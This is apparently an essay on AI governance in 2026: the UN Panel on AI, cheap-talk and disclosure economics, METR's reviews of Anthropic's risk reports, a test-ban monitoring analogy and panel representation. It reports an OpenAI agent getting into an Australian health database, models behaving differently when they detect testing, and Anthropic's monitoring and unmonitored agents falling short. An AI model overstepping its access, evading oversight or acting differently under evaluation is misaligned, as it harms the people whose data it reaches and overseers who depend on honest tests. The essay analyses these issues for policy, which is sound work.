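User states learn very little from the channel between Washington and Beijing. They have heard that guardrails are necessary, but not what the guardrails are or which evidence persuaded the two presidents. They may need that evidence urgently. On 23 September Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics, and the channel gives Australia no right to a warning. Guterres had called for wider disclosure the day before, saying that the countries leading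 in AI must share information on emerging safety risks, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026).

Both builder states are also gathering partners, mostly by offering technology. Kratsios told the India summit that a focus on speculative risks "isolates developing countries from full participation in the AI economy". He offered these countries American AI systems, loans to buy them and technical volunteers from a new branch of the Peace Corps. In June, the United States and 34 other countries signed a statement on AI's opportunities at a Washington summit on secure supply chains. IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026) reports that Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, urged countries there to seek "innovation sovereignty", which he defined as the ability to contribute to future breakthroughs.

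China, which also supports the UN Panel, has founded a World AI Cooperation Organization with 29 signatories. It has no Western members and few African ones. In the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise, participants thought the organization was more about appearances than clear commitments.

A health ministry could gain much from either offer. American finance might pay for a diagnostic system the ministry could not otherwise afford. But the ministry would still need to know how often the system is wrong, and the seller's government is an awkward source for that information. Participants in the same discussion said that many countries in the American-led supply-chain group already want reassurance that they will keep their access to frontier models.

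### What the Panel loses without American support

The Panel still has access to most American science. Kumar and Palmer serve in a personal capacity and do not need the US government's approval. The Panel can also cite any published American study.

Without the American government's support, the Panel loses a potential source of information and money that individual scientists cannot replace. The government sees some frontier models before their release, and Kumar and Palmer cannot pass on what it learns. A supportive administration could declassify some of its findings or press companies to answer the Panel's questions. It could also help pay for the Panel, which depends partly on voluntary contributions.

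The greater loss may come when the state with the most influence over frontier developers does not accept the assessment. A common account of the risks is supposed to let governments argue about policy without first arguing about facts, and it does this less well without that state's agreement. Participants in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarised agreed that American engagement would improve any multilateral forum's chances. They also doubted that the General Assembly would achieve much on AI unless the United States and China cooperated on specific problems, such as incidents involving open-weight models.

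User states also learn little from American opposition about whether the Panel is right. Lovelace, Kratsios and Trump objected to the UN's role and to what they saw as its fearfulness. These political objections do not help a minister in Nairobi decide which findings to doubt. An American reviewer who disputed the Panel's evidence on cyberattacks, and explained why, would help the minister far more.

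## Whether a state can trust a risk assessment it cannot check

Developing countries rely on AI that they "cannot inspect, and do not control", as Maria Ressa told the General Assembly in June 2026, according to the automatic record from UN Transcripts. They also depend on others for information about it. A minister in Ghana who wants to know how dangerous a new American model is could ask its developer or the US government. They know the most about it, but both have a stake in what Ghana does with the answer. The minister cannot tell whether they are being honest, and so has to discount their answers even when they are true. Economists have worked out how large the discount should be, at least in simple cases.

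### What an expert with its own interests can convey

Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel set out the standard theory in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). An expert knows a fact and sends a message about it to a listener, who then acts. The expert faces no penalty for lying and the listener cannot check the message, so economists call this "cheap talk". The expert and the listener want somewhat different things, and both know it.

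In the usual worked example, the fact is a risk equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The listener estimates the risk, and the listener's loss is the square of the error, so an estimate 0.2 too high gives a loss of 0.04. The expert wants the estimate to differ from the truth by a fixed amount, b, and the expert's loss is the square of the estimate's distance from that target. For example, an expert who wants the estimate to be too low by b = 0.1 would want the listener to estimate 0.5 when the true risk is 0.6.

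Exact figures are useless here. If the listener believed every figure, the expert would report 0.5 when the risk was 0.6. A listener who understood this would add 0.1 to each report. The expert would then report 0.4, and the listener would have to add 0.2. However long this continued, the reports would never be both exact and believed.

Vaguer messages can be credible. Suppose the expert says only "low" or "high", and the listener takes "low" to mean a risk below 0.7 and "high" a risk above it. The listener's best estimate is then the middle of the range, which is 0.35 for "low" and 0.85 for "high". If the risk is exactly 0.7, an expert who wants the estimate to be 0.1 too low wants the listener to believe 0.6. Both estimates are 0.25 away from that, so the expert doesn't mind which message it sends. The expert does better with "low" if the risk is below 0.7 and with "high" if it is above,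 so it has no reason to lie. For an expert who wants the estimate to be 0.1 too high, the split is at 0.3 by the same reasoning.

In general, N different messages are possible only if 2N(N − 1)b is less than 1. When b is 0.1, this expression equals 0.4 for two messages and 1.2 for three, so the listener can believe at most two. When b reaches 0.25, even two messages fail because the split between them would be at the very end of the scale, and a sensible listener ignores the expert.

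Two messages still reduce the listener's loss substantially. A listener who hears nothing guesses 0.5 and has an average loss of 1/12, or about 0.083. If the listener knows the risk is within a range of width w, the average loss is w²/12, and the risk falls in that range with probability w. With the split at 0.7, the expected loss is therefore 0.7 × 0.49/12 + 0.3 × 0.09/12, or about 0.031. If b were only 0.05, the expert could send three believable messages and the expected loss would fall to about 0.016.

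The distrust also hurts the expert. The listener already corrects for the expert's bias, so the expert cannot shift the estimate on average, and the vagueness adds to its loss. With b at 0.1, the expert's expected loss is 0.041, compared with 0.010 if it could commit to telling the exact truth. An honest developer therefore has a selfish reason to let someone check its claims.

Suppose the expert is a builder state that user states suspect of playing down risk to sell AI. When it calls a system low-risk, the true figure could be anything up to 0.7. When it admits that the risk is high, the figure must be above 0.7. If others instead suspect the builder state of exaggerating risk to justify restricting access, a warning could mean any figure from 0.3 upwards, while a reassurance means the figure is below 0.3. In both cases, a user state learns most from statements that go against the builder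 state's interest.

The United States has given other countries grounds for both suspicions. It has offered developing countries loans to buy American AI, and in June it barred foreigners from using Claude Fable 5, the public version of Anthropic's Mythos 5, a ban the Brennan Center (2026) called "chaotic". Officials may have found something alarming in the model, but a comment in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggested that they were not seriously frightened and were using the law to hurt a company they had been feuding with for almost a year. A foreign ministry could not tell which explanation was true. In Crawford and Sobel's model, the listener knows which way the expert is biased, but user states often don't know this.

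All this is only an illustration. Nobody has estimated b for a government, and AI risk is not a single number between 0 and 1. Governments also deal with each other repeatedly, so a state that misleads others may face consequences later. The expert in the model knows the truth exactly, whereas AI developers are often unsure how dangerous their own systems are.

### Listening to two rivals

A listener may learn more from two biased experts than from one. In *A Model of Expertise* (2001), Vijay Krishna and John Morgan let the listener consult two experts in turn, both of whom know the truth. If both are biased in the same direction, the listener does no better than by consulting only the less biased one. If they are biased in opposite directions, and not too extremely, consulting both helps, because an exaggeration that suits one expert harms the other, who then has a reason to contradict it.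 When the first expert can also answer the second's objections, the listener may learn the whole truth.

A user state might hope to use the United States and China in this way, by asking each about the other's AI. Officials in each country would gladly point out a dangerous flaw in the other's systems.

Both experts in the model know the truth, but each builder state knows mainly about its own companies' closed systems. China cannot contradict an American statement about the internals of Mythos 5 if it has never seen them. The two governments also may not be biased in opposite directions. Both want to export AI, and if both therefore want foreign customers to stay calm, a second opinion adds little.

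Open-weight models fit the theory better, because a developer's rivals can download and test the same files. If an American agency reports that a Chinese open model gives dangerous advice, the Chinese developer can repeat the test and reply, and so can an institute in Singapore. For closed models, independent critics are the most inclined to contradict a developer's reassurances, but they usually have much less access than the developer.

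### Claims that somebody can verify

Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom reached a more hopeful result in separate papers in 1981. They studied experts who can keep quiet but cannot lie, such as a seller who chooses whether to publish a certified test of a product.

Suppose many developers each know their own system's risk, these risks are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and any developer can publish a certified figure for free. If nobody published, buyers would assume a risk of 0.5 for every system, so all developers with a figure below 0.5 would publish. Buyers would then know that the remaining systems were between 0.5 and 1 and would assume 0.75, so everyone below 0.75 would publish too. This continues until only the developer with the worst figure has nothing to gain from publishing. Buyers therefore learn every system's risk without a regulator requiring disclosure, because they assume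 that unpublished figures are worse than published ones.

The theory's assumptions help explain why AI companies do not publish everything. One is that buyers know the evidence exists. The economist Ronald Dye showed in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) that experts can hide bad news when some of those who stay silent really have nothing to report. A government that sees no Kiswahili safety results for a chatbot cannot tell whether the developer got poor results or never ran the test, and the developer may even prefer not to run it.

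Companies can also have good reasons to withhold information. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some of the company's safety information could help malicious actors, and some is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing power and training. Both reasons are credible, but a company could also use them to hide bad results.

Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI are too general for anyone to confirm or refute cleanly. Ajeya Cotra works on investigations at METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI, but she was writing in her own name. Even a precise test can mislead if an AI model behaves differently when it detects that it is being tested. The limitations section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes the possibility that such awareness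 is more common than the company believes.

Cotra therefore wants outside investigators to publish as much of their evidence as they can, along with their verdicts. Other scientists would still have to trust investigators not to lie, but they could judge for themselves what the evidence meant. In a user state, a ministry with no testers of its own may never read the evidence, but it can benefit if scientists in Brazil, India or South Africa do.

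### Which governments see unreleased AI

Developers choose most of what outside testers see, and the UN Panel cannot require them to show more. According to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), the institutions that should independently assess AI's capabilities and risks are "embryonic".

The American government is in a much better position than other governments to check a risk assessment. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which tells national security agencies to build a classified benchmark of AI models' cyber capabilities. According to Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, the agencies also had to design a framework through which developers can voluntarily ask whether an unreleased model qualifies for review. Conner (2026) writes in *The Many Open Questions* that under this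 framework the government can get access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release.

The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but declined to publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. As a result, outsiders do not know which models it covers or who may read it. Conner points out that they also do not know whether it stops developers from sharing models with other governments. If it does, Britain's AI Security Institute could lose early access even if the companies were willing to give it. Because the framework is secret, other governments cannot tell whether American policy had anything to do with the institute not receiving Mythos 5.1 in September.

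The classified benchmark adds to the problem. American officials will know more about the hacking abilities of new models and can use this to protect American networks. But if they assured Kenya that a model had passed, Kenya could not repeat the test or even find out what it measured, so it would still have to take the assurance on trust.

### What METR saw at Anthropic

METR's work at Anthropic shows in unusual detail how access changes an assessment. In June 2026 METR tested Mythos 5 through an API, an interface for sending requests to an AI model, and received a little additional information from the company. It ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks, but these were not hard enough to set an upper limit on what the model could do (METR, 2026).

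When METR (2026) assessed Mythos 5.1, it had better access than almost any government has, but it still had to rely mainly on evidence from the model's developer, Anthropic. Anthropic supplied scores on 212 benchmarks, answered a questionnaire and made one employee available for an interview. METR also had ten business days of access to run a few tests of its own, with the model's reasoning visible. METR drafted a summary, Anthropic had the chance to edit it, and METR approved the final text.

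METR has also reviewed the risk reports in which Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. In its February 2026 report, Anthropic rated the risk from AI that automates research and development as very low. After reading non-public material, METR (2026) concluded in May that the company had not adequately supported this rating.

In October, METR reviewed a section of Anthropic's August report on misalignment, meaning AI that pursues aims its developers did not intend. Anthropic had published a redacted version and let the reviewers read the internal one. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) write that the examples missing from the public version led them to think the company's monitoring of its AI was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Their best guess was still that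 the risk of catastrophe was low, but mainly because the models had limited abilities, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards. A user state with only the public report would have overestimated how good the monitoring was.

In the public version, Anthropic admitted problems that the blogger thezvi (Zvi Mowshowitz) goes through in *Anthropic Risk Report*, including an instance of unmonitored AI agents with access to sensitive resources. By Crawford and Sobel's reasoning, a reader should take such admissions seriously because they go against the company's interest. But Anthropic had something worse to report about its monitoring, and its frankness might have led a reader to conclude otherwise.

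One review of one company is not enough to show that public risk reports usually present companies too favorably. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report, so they could not look for examples that the company had left out of both the internal and public versions. Anthropic could also have blocked publication or redacted the review, though it did neither.

A difference between private and public wording turned up again in November, over how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. In its public report, the company had written that research was significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two, and that the company thought the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated from the private figures that one of the main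 indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

Anthropic's public sentence was consistent with its private estimate, but a reader could take it to mean 1.2 as easily as 1.97. A rule against false statements would not have helped. METR, which had access to the private report, agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low. But METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

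Anthropic had by then agreed to better terms. On 15 October it announced that METR's team would get access much like an employee's. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that six evaluators moved into the company's offices and can publish their conclusions without a company veto. Anthropic said the aim was for evaluators to understand a company's systems as well as the company does. Other developers may follow, since the companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

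The new terms let METR see much more, but its readers benefited less. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could state their main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR had the right to disclose that material had been redacted, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

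That table fixes one of the problems with Grossman and Milgrom's result, because readers now know the missing evidence exists. They still cannot treat its absence as a sign of bad results, since a company with excellent safety results would also want to hide its research methods from competitors. METR added that much of the redacted evidence was open to several plausible interpretations. So readers have to trust METR's judgement as well as its honesty, which Cotra hoped to avoid.

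Redactions are not always this heavy. In early 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot study of the risk that AI agents inside these companies could escape control. The resulting report, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, had no redactions that mattered to its conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the text. Companies probably guard evidence about the speed of their research more closely because it is worth more to competitors.

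Some critics doubt that METR can check Anthropic at all. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic couldn't withdraw. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks the standards for financial auditors would probably require METR to step aside.

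For Kenya, the question seems to be whom to trust instead of the company. METR sells no AI, so its assessment should count for more than Anthropic's. But METR is an American organisation that Anthropic invited in, and no user state had a say in the choice. Anthropic also chose to work with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. If companies let other governments nominate some of the embedded evaluators, Kenya might trust the result more, even if it never saw the evidence.

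The UN Panel does not solve this problem, because it can cite METR's conclusions but, like other readers, cannot see the redacted material. A minister who relied on a passage about Anthropic in the Panel's next report could be trusting the Panel's reading of METR's judgement of evidence that Anthropic supplied.

### How the nuclear test-ban organisation shares evidence

States faced a similar inequality over nuclear tests. Only a few could detect a small underground explosion on another continent, and the rest had to decide whether to believe them. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 addressed this with a shared monitoring system, planned to have 321 stations and 16 laboratories around the world. The stations record vibrations in the ground, sound waves in the oceans and the air, and traces of radioactive material.

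The treaty's organisation in Vienna, the CTBTO, collects the readings. All member states can get both the raw data and the organisation's analysis, whatever their wealth or technical ability. The CTBTO also trains analysts from developing countries and supplies software, and sometimes equipment, for national data centres. The treaty leaves it to governments, not the CTBTO, to judge whether an event was a nuclear test.

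North Korea's first nuclear test, in October 2006, was small and the monitoring network was far from complete, but more than 20 of the network's seismic stations recorded the explosion. About two weeks later, a station at Yellowknife in northern Canada detected a radioactive gas consistent with a release from the test site. A government in West Africa could study the same readings as Washington. The network lets other countries check accusations of secret testing for themselves.

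An international body could copy much of this for AI models that are already on sale. It could buy access like any other customer, run the same tests on each model in many languages, and send governments the full answers along with the scores. Kenyan officials could then read what a chatbot had told a user in Kiswahili instead of relying on someone else's grade. The body could train officials to interpret the results, for far less than it would cost each country to test every model alone. Leaving the final judgement to governments would also suit the UN, whose Panel is not allowed to recommend policies.

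Frontier AI leaves some physical traces too. Large data centres are visible from space and use a great deal of electricity, so outsiders can estimate a company's computing power without asking it. These estimates are AI's closest equivalent to seismic readings, but they are much less informative because a data centre looks the same whether it is training a dangerous model or serving millions of harmless chats.

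The comparison doesn't hold for unreleased models, because outsiders can test a model on a company's private servers only if the company agrees, while shock waves from an explosion can be detected from another country without permission. A seismic station can also stay useful for decades because the physics of explosions doesn't change, but many AI tests become too easy within a year or two. Finally, some AI models can detect when they are being tested and may behave differently, whereas monitoring has no effect on how a bomb explodes.

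Some AI evidence is also too dangerous to share with every government. Seismic readings do not help anyone build a bomb, but if a model gave testers a working attack on a power grid, sending the full answer to 193 governments would spread the attack. A shared body could send every government the score and a description of the test, and let a few vetted experts from different regions see the rest. Most governments would have to trust those experts, but they could help choose them.

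The treaty also provides for on-site inspections, which come closest to METR's work inside Anthropic. If 30 of the 51 members of the CTBTO's executive council approve an inspection, the state concerned cannot refuse it, although it may shield secrets unrelated to the suspected test. Anthropic's redactions protect its secrets in a similar way, but METR is there because the company invited it, whereas the treaty would let other states insist on an inspection.

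No on-site inspection has ever taken place under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, because the treaty is not yet in force. It needs ratification by 44 named states, and the United States and China are among those that have signed but not ratified. Even without their ratification, the treaty's organization, the CTBTO, has been sending data from its monitoring network to member states since 2000. Similarly, states that only use AI might be able to start sharing test results on released models without the consent of the two builder states, but they would need that consent to inspect anything inside the AI companies.

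## Whether members from developing countries change what an assessment says

A government that cannot check an assessment's evidence can at least look at who wrote it. When the General Assembly appointed the UN Panel in February 2026, Mexico's delegate praised the "solid balance" of its membership, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*.

People use "representation" for the nationality of a panel's members, the range of research they review and the choice of questions. A panel could do well on one of these and badly on the others. Half its members might come from developing countries while most of the studies they read are American, because there are few others. Or it might review research from every continent and still give most of its pages to dangers that worry people in San Francisco more than people in Kampala.

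### The UN Panel's 40 members

The list of members in the United Nations report of July 2026 has 37 nationalities, four more than the number of countries that co-chair Maria Ressa had given the General Assembly in June. By the UN's regional groups, the members divide like this:

| Regional group | Panel members | UN member states |
|---|---|---|
| Western Europe and others | 15 | 29 |
| Asia-Pacific | 10 | 54 |
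| Africa | 8 | 54 |
| Latin America and Caribbean | 4 | 33 |
| Eastern Europe | 3 | 23 |

The "Western Europe and others" group, which includes the United States, Canada, Australia, Israel and Türkiye, has 15% of the UN's member states and 38% of the Panel's seats. The United States and China have two members each, and the other 36 of the Panel's 40 members are from user states. Germany is the only user state with two. Nineteen members, including the two from China, come from the G77 and China, a bloc with more than two-thirds of the UN's membership. A few of those 19 are from rich countries such as Singapore, while Indonesia and Bangladesh, which together have about 450 million people, have no members on the Panel.

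Members' nationalities are only a rough guide to where they work. Of the eight Africans, Adji Bousso Dieng of Senegal teaches at Princeton, Rita Orji of Nigeria at Dalhousie University in Canada and Mennatallah El-Assady of Egypt at ETH Zurich. Hoda Heidari of Iran, Aleksandra Korolova of Latvia and Alvitta Ottley of Saint Kitts and Nevis all work at American universities. Ressa told the General Assembly that many members are "hybrid" like her, living in one country and moving between several, according to the automatic record from UN Transcripts. Such members may understand both a laboratory in New Jersey and a clinic in Dakar, but they may know less about what the clinic's staff use now than a colleague who stayed at home.

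Oweke counted, for the Council on Foreign Relations, four members whose main jobs are at large American technology companies. A count by nationality also treats these four as user-state members. With the two Americans, the two Chinese and the four foreign professors at American universities, they make about a dozen members who have the nationality of a builder state or an employer based in one. That is still a minority, but it is three times the number counted by nationality alone.

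Every member has promised not to seek or accept instructions from a government or anyone else, including an employer, as UN rules for outside experts require. But the promise does little about the sympathy people tend to feel for the company that pays them, which makes the lack of a public rule on when to withdraw from a discussion more serious. The Panel has been more open about its funding. Its donors so far are the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, an American philanthropic organisation. They include no developing country and no company that builds frontier AI.

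Non-members also helped with the writing. Nine rapporteurs came from UN bodies, and three people from the UN's university supported the editing and drafting and answered to the Panel on content. Britain had asked in June how members and non-members divided the drafting, and the names and reporting lines are a partial answer.

Ukraine objected to the Russian member, Andrei Neznamov, over his ties to a state, including a role in managing a state-owned bank. The United Nations summary does not name the bank.

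A passage in the Panel's report shows why readers might care about such ties. The Panel writes that an AI health assistant in "a national digital health application" reached 93% diagnostic accuracy when sorting patients, against 85% for a "comparable foreign solution". It names neither the products nor the country, but it cites a trade-press article about an assistant from the health business of Sber, Russia's largest bank, which the state controls. Nothing shows who proposed the passage, and Neznamov may have had no part in it. Either way, 40 experts approved a report that ranks one medical product above an unnamed rival on the weak evidence of a trade-press article.

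### What the IPCC's authors changed

Climate scientists have argued about representation for more than 30 years. Ho-Lem, Zerriffi and Kandlikar (2011), in *Who participates in the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change and why*, counted the nationalities of authors in the IPCC's first four assessments, published between 1990 and 2007. More than three-quarters were from Europe and North America, and nearly half the world's countries had never had an author. In a regression, participation was associated with a country's income per person, population, higher education and use of English. Much of the imbalance therefore arose long before the IPCC chose any authors, in school systems and research budgets it does not control.

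Developing countries and economies in transition, which are mostly former communist states, have since supplied a growing share of IPCC authors. By the IPCC's own count, their share rose from 37% for the fifth assessment to 44% for the sixth and 51% for the seventh, whose authors it named in 2025. The UN Panel began with roughly the share that the IPCC took 35 years to reach.

The IPCC's list of nationalities leaves out some of the same complications as the Panel's. Corbera, Calvet-Mir and colleagues (2016), in *Patterns of authorship in the IPCC Working Group III report*, traced the careers of the people who wrote the 2014 volume on cutting emissions. American and British institutions dominated their training.

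Giving developing countries more seats also did not create more research. *Climate change research and analysis in India* (Kandlikar and Sagar, 1999) described a divide between North and South in the capacity to do research, which left India poorly placed to shape or challenge international assessments.

Around 1990 the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that India's rice fields emitted about 38 million tonnes of methane a year, largely by extrapolating from measurements in other countries. Indian scientists then measured emissions in Indian fields and estimated about 4 million tonnes. An Indian author who had joined the IPCC before those measurements could have said that the American figure looked wrong, but would have had no better estimate to offer.

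Governments had more effect than authors in a dispute over the value of human life. In a chapter for the IPCC's 1995 assessment, economists valued a life in a poor country at a tenth or less of a life in a rich country, because they based the value on what people could pay to avoid risk. India and other developing countries objected strongly. The economists kept their chapter, but governments had to approve the summary for policymakers, and its final version stressed that there was no consensus on how to value lives. Governments do not approve the UN Panel's text, so a developing country that objected to something similar in a Panel report would have to rely on the Panel's members to raise the objection.

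In *Institutions for Scientific Advice* (2002), Frank Biermann examined how developing countries received global environmental assessments, with India as his main case. He argued that the IPCC gained legitimacy in these countries as they took a larger part in it. That is plausible, but the IPCC's reforms gave their governments more say and their scientists more seats at the same time, so his cases cannot show which change increased trust.

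None of this research proves that adding authors from developing countries changed what the IPCC concluded. Proving that would require comparing two panels that reviewed the same studies and differed only in their members. The IPCC's membership, the research it reviewed and its procedures all changed together.

An assessment's sources may also stay much the same when its authors change. *Equity assessment of global mitigation pathways in the IPCC Sixth Assessment Report* (Kanitkar, Mythri and Jayaraman, 2024) examined more than 500 scenarios for cutting emissions and found that incomes and energy use in Africa and South Asia stayed far below those of rich regions until at least 2050. For the Sixth Assessment, 44% of the IPCC's authors were from developing countries and economies in transition, but most of the scenarios came from modelling teams in rich countries.

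### Whose research the UN Panel had to work with

The UN Panel acknowledges that its economic sources are skewed towards rich, English-speaking countries, and warns that policy based on them may not suit the places where two-thirds of the world's workers live. The exceptions it cites are broad estimates of which jobs AI could affect. For example, the International Labour Organization and the World Bank found that exposure to AI in Latin America is concentrated among urban, educated people in formal jobs. A minister can learn from this who might be affected, but not whether anyone has lost work.

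Even the comparison between rich countries is weaker than it looks, because the studies behind it used different methods. The Panel contrasts the fall in employment among young Americans in exposed occupations with the near-zero effects in Denmark, and calls the difference evidence that one technology can have different outcomes under different institutions. That could be right, since Danish employers and unions work very differently from American ones. But Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) used records from a large American payroll company to compare young workers in more and less exposed occupations. Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) surveyed Danish workers in 11 occupations, linked their answers to official registers, and compared people and workplaces that had adopted chatbots with those that had not. Part of the gap might disappear if someone ran the American method in Denmark.

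Both methods also depend on records that many countries lack. A market trader in Accra who loses customers to an AI service does not appear in any payroll database. Researchers would need household surveys to study workers like her, and these are slow and expensive.

The Panel uses research from developing countries where somebody has paid for it. It reports that AI has helped screen more than 600,000 people in India for an eye disease caused by diabetes, and that this prevented blindness because a care network was already in place to treat those who had it. It cites a UNICEF estimate that 1.2 million children in 11 countries of the global South have had their images turned into sexualised deepfakes. It also cites a study of medical translation into Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, in which software translated "intravenous antibiotics" as "intravenous insecticides".

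Some of this evidence came from Panel members' own work, the clearest sign in the report of who sat on the Panel. Bilal Mateen, who is from Pakistan, co-wrote the study behind a finding that AI support improved care in Kenya. Tuka Alhanai of the United Arab Emirates co-wrote a study on African languages. Anna Korhonen of Finland co-wrote the paper behind the figure of 1,000 languages that Guterres used in Barbados.

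Members can therefore change what a report contains, but how they change it depends on the research they know, not their nationality. A Finn supplied the best-known figure on neglected languages, and a Pakistani supplied evidence about Kenya. Relying on members' own research has a drawback, because people are poor judges of their own papers. The Panel could reduce this problem by having someone else assess any study that a member wrote.

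Only three of the report's 386 references are to pages in a language other than English. One is a French government page on mental health, and the other two are posts by Russian companies about their own AI models.

Several governments had raised these issues before the report came out. Indonesia said that evidence from developing countries was limited, and urged the Panel to work with researchers in the global South and expand regional case studies. The European Union asked how the Panel would capture AI's effects where data is scarce, and Uganda asked how it would use African datasets and expertise. Ethiopia asked more generally what gaps in method the Panel had run into and how it had dealt with them.

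The co-chairs had little time to answer dozens of questions. Ressa pointed to the balance of the Panel's membership and its attention to languages, and Yoshua Bengio had mentioned a possible mechanism for consulting outside experts, but neither explained how the Panel decides what to conclude about a country with no studies. The July report only partly answers Ethiopia's question. It discusses the shortage of research from poorer countries, but its closing section doesn't include that shortage among its seven examples of evidence gaps, which range from productivity to the supply chain.

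### Who decides what to ask

Indonesia also asked how the Panel identifies the most important unanswered scientific questions, "especially those that matter most for the developing countries". Bengio named the problem of making AI agents follow instructions, and later added cyberattacks. Both could hurt Indonesia as much as any other country. But Indonesia had wanted to know what is different for developing countries, and Bengio could have given the same answer to the United States.

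Members from developing countries seem to have influenced the balance of the first report. Ressa told the Assembly that the debate ran "from risks to opportunities" and that the global majority had a "very deep voice" in looking for the opportunities. The report has long passages on farming, health workers and underserved languages. The International AI Safety Report of the same year concentrates on frontier risks, and its writers list no employers in Africa, Latin America or India.

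The two groups also had different instructions, so membership may not explain the difference between their reports. The General Assembly told the UN Panel to cover opportunities, while Bengio had narrowed the other report on purpose. A panel of 40 Europeans with the UN Panel's mandate would also have had to write about opportunities, though perhaps less about smallholders.

Governments may have had more effect on the choice of later subjects. On the day of the appointments, China asked the Panel to make capacity-building a core issue. The Panel did not include it in its July list of subjects for future briefs, but published a brief on it in November. Governments had ranked capacity-building first in the consultations for the Global Dialogue, and the Panel had promised to take the Dialogue's outcomes into account. The requests therefore probably helped, although members may have wanted the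 subject anyway. If they did help, a user state can influence what the Panel studies even without a national on it.

### Ways to widen the evidence

**Regional case studies** are the quickest remedy governments have proposed. A researcher in Nairobi could document in a few months how fraudsters use AI in mobile-money scams, and the Panel could cite the result in its next report. A good case study shows how a harm happens and what stopped it, but not how common the harm is, so a collection of vivid cases could mislead a ministry about which harms to prioritize.

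Commissioned research can show how large a problem is, as India's measurements did for methane. The resolution confines the Panel to existing research, but UN agencies, development banks and governments can still pay for new studies that the Panel could then review. UNICEF's estimate of deepfake abuse is an example. The Panel could help by publishing a ranked list of missing studies, with a sentence on the decision each would inform. A survey of AI's effects on informal workers in five countries would improve the Panel's economics chapter more than adding five economists would. But the survey would take a year or more, and the AI tools it covered would have changed by then.

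**Sources in other languages** are easier to add, because the studies already exist. Lynch, Fernández-Llamazares and colleagues (2021, *One Earth*) found that the international biodiversity panel's culturally diverse teams still relied overwhelmingly on sources in English. Members who read Portuguese or Arabic evidently do not bring in that literature unless that is part of their job.

Evidence in languages other than English could be worth adding. *Tapping into non-English-language science for the conservation of global biodiversity* (Amano et al., 2021) screened more than 400,000 papers in 16 languages and found 1,234 that tested whether a conservation measure worked. Adding them to the English-language evidence extended the area it covered by 12–25%. These studies often had weaker designs, so reviewers had to judge them with care. The gain may be smaller for AI research, since so many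 researchers publish in English wherever they live, but labour ministries, courts and hospitals mostly write in their own languages. The Sber figure illustrates why sources from outside the usual countries need the same scrutiny as any others.

All three remedies take time, and the members already held more than 60 online meetings between March and the end of June on top of their usual jobs. A professor with research assistants can search for studies between meetings more easily than one who teaches full time in Ouagadougou. Hiring an assistant for each member who lacks one would be a modest expense and might improve the content more than adding another member would.

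### Whether inclusion is decoration

Some critics think inclusion can make matters worse by lending respectability to a process that others control. Chan, Okolo and colleagues (2021), in *The Limits of Global Inclusion in AI Development*, borrow the term "participation-washing" for cases where participation alone gives a project moral legitimacy. They want to redistribute power, which they think matters more than adding people from underrepresented groups.

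Their examples come from the AI industry. Workers for the data-labelling company Samasource earned about $8 a day, while the company made $19 million in 2019. These workers helped build AI but had no say in what it was for. The problem was subtler in research laboratories. Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft had 68% of their 62 AI laboratories outside the United States but 68% of the laboratories' staff inside it. A map of the laboratories would have made the workforce look far more international than it was. These figures are from about 2020, but a map of the UN Panel members' nationalities can mislead in the same way.

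The criticism that members from developing countries are decoration applies only partly to the Panel. These members are authors with the same rights over the text as the Americans, and one of them, Ressa, is a co-chair, so they have real power over the wording. They have much less power over which studies exist, because companies, foundations and governments in rich countries pay for most of the research. The criticism would be fair if governments treated the list of 37 nationalities as proof that the findings apply in 37 countries.

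*Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?* (Abungu, Malonza and Adan, 2023) takes a more hopeful view. It argues that developing countries have influence that outsiders overlook, and that countries such as India, Brazil and Singapore could affect whether advanced AI causes a global catastrophe. Some could host the supercomputers or data centres that train it; India's national programme had already built 18 supercomputers. Some have workers who provide feedback for training models, and programmers who can adapt open models in dangerous ways. Developing countries have also shaped international rules, for instance by insisting that public health should come before drug patents.

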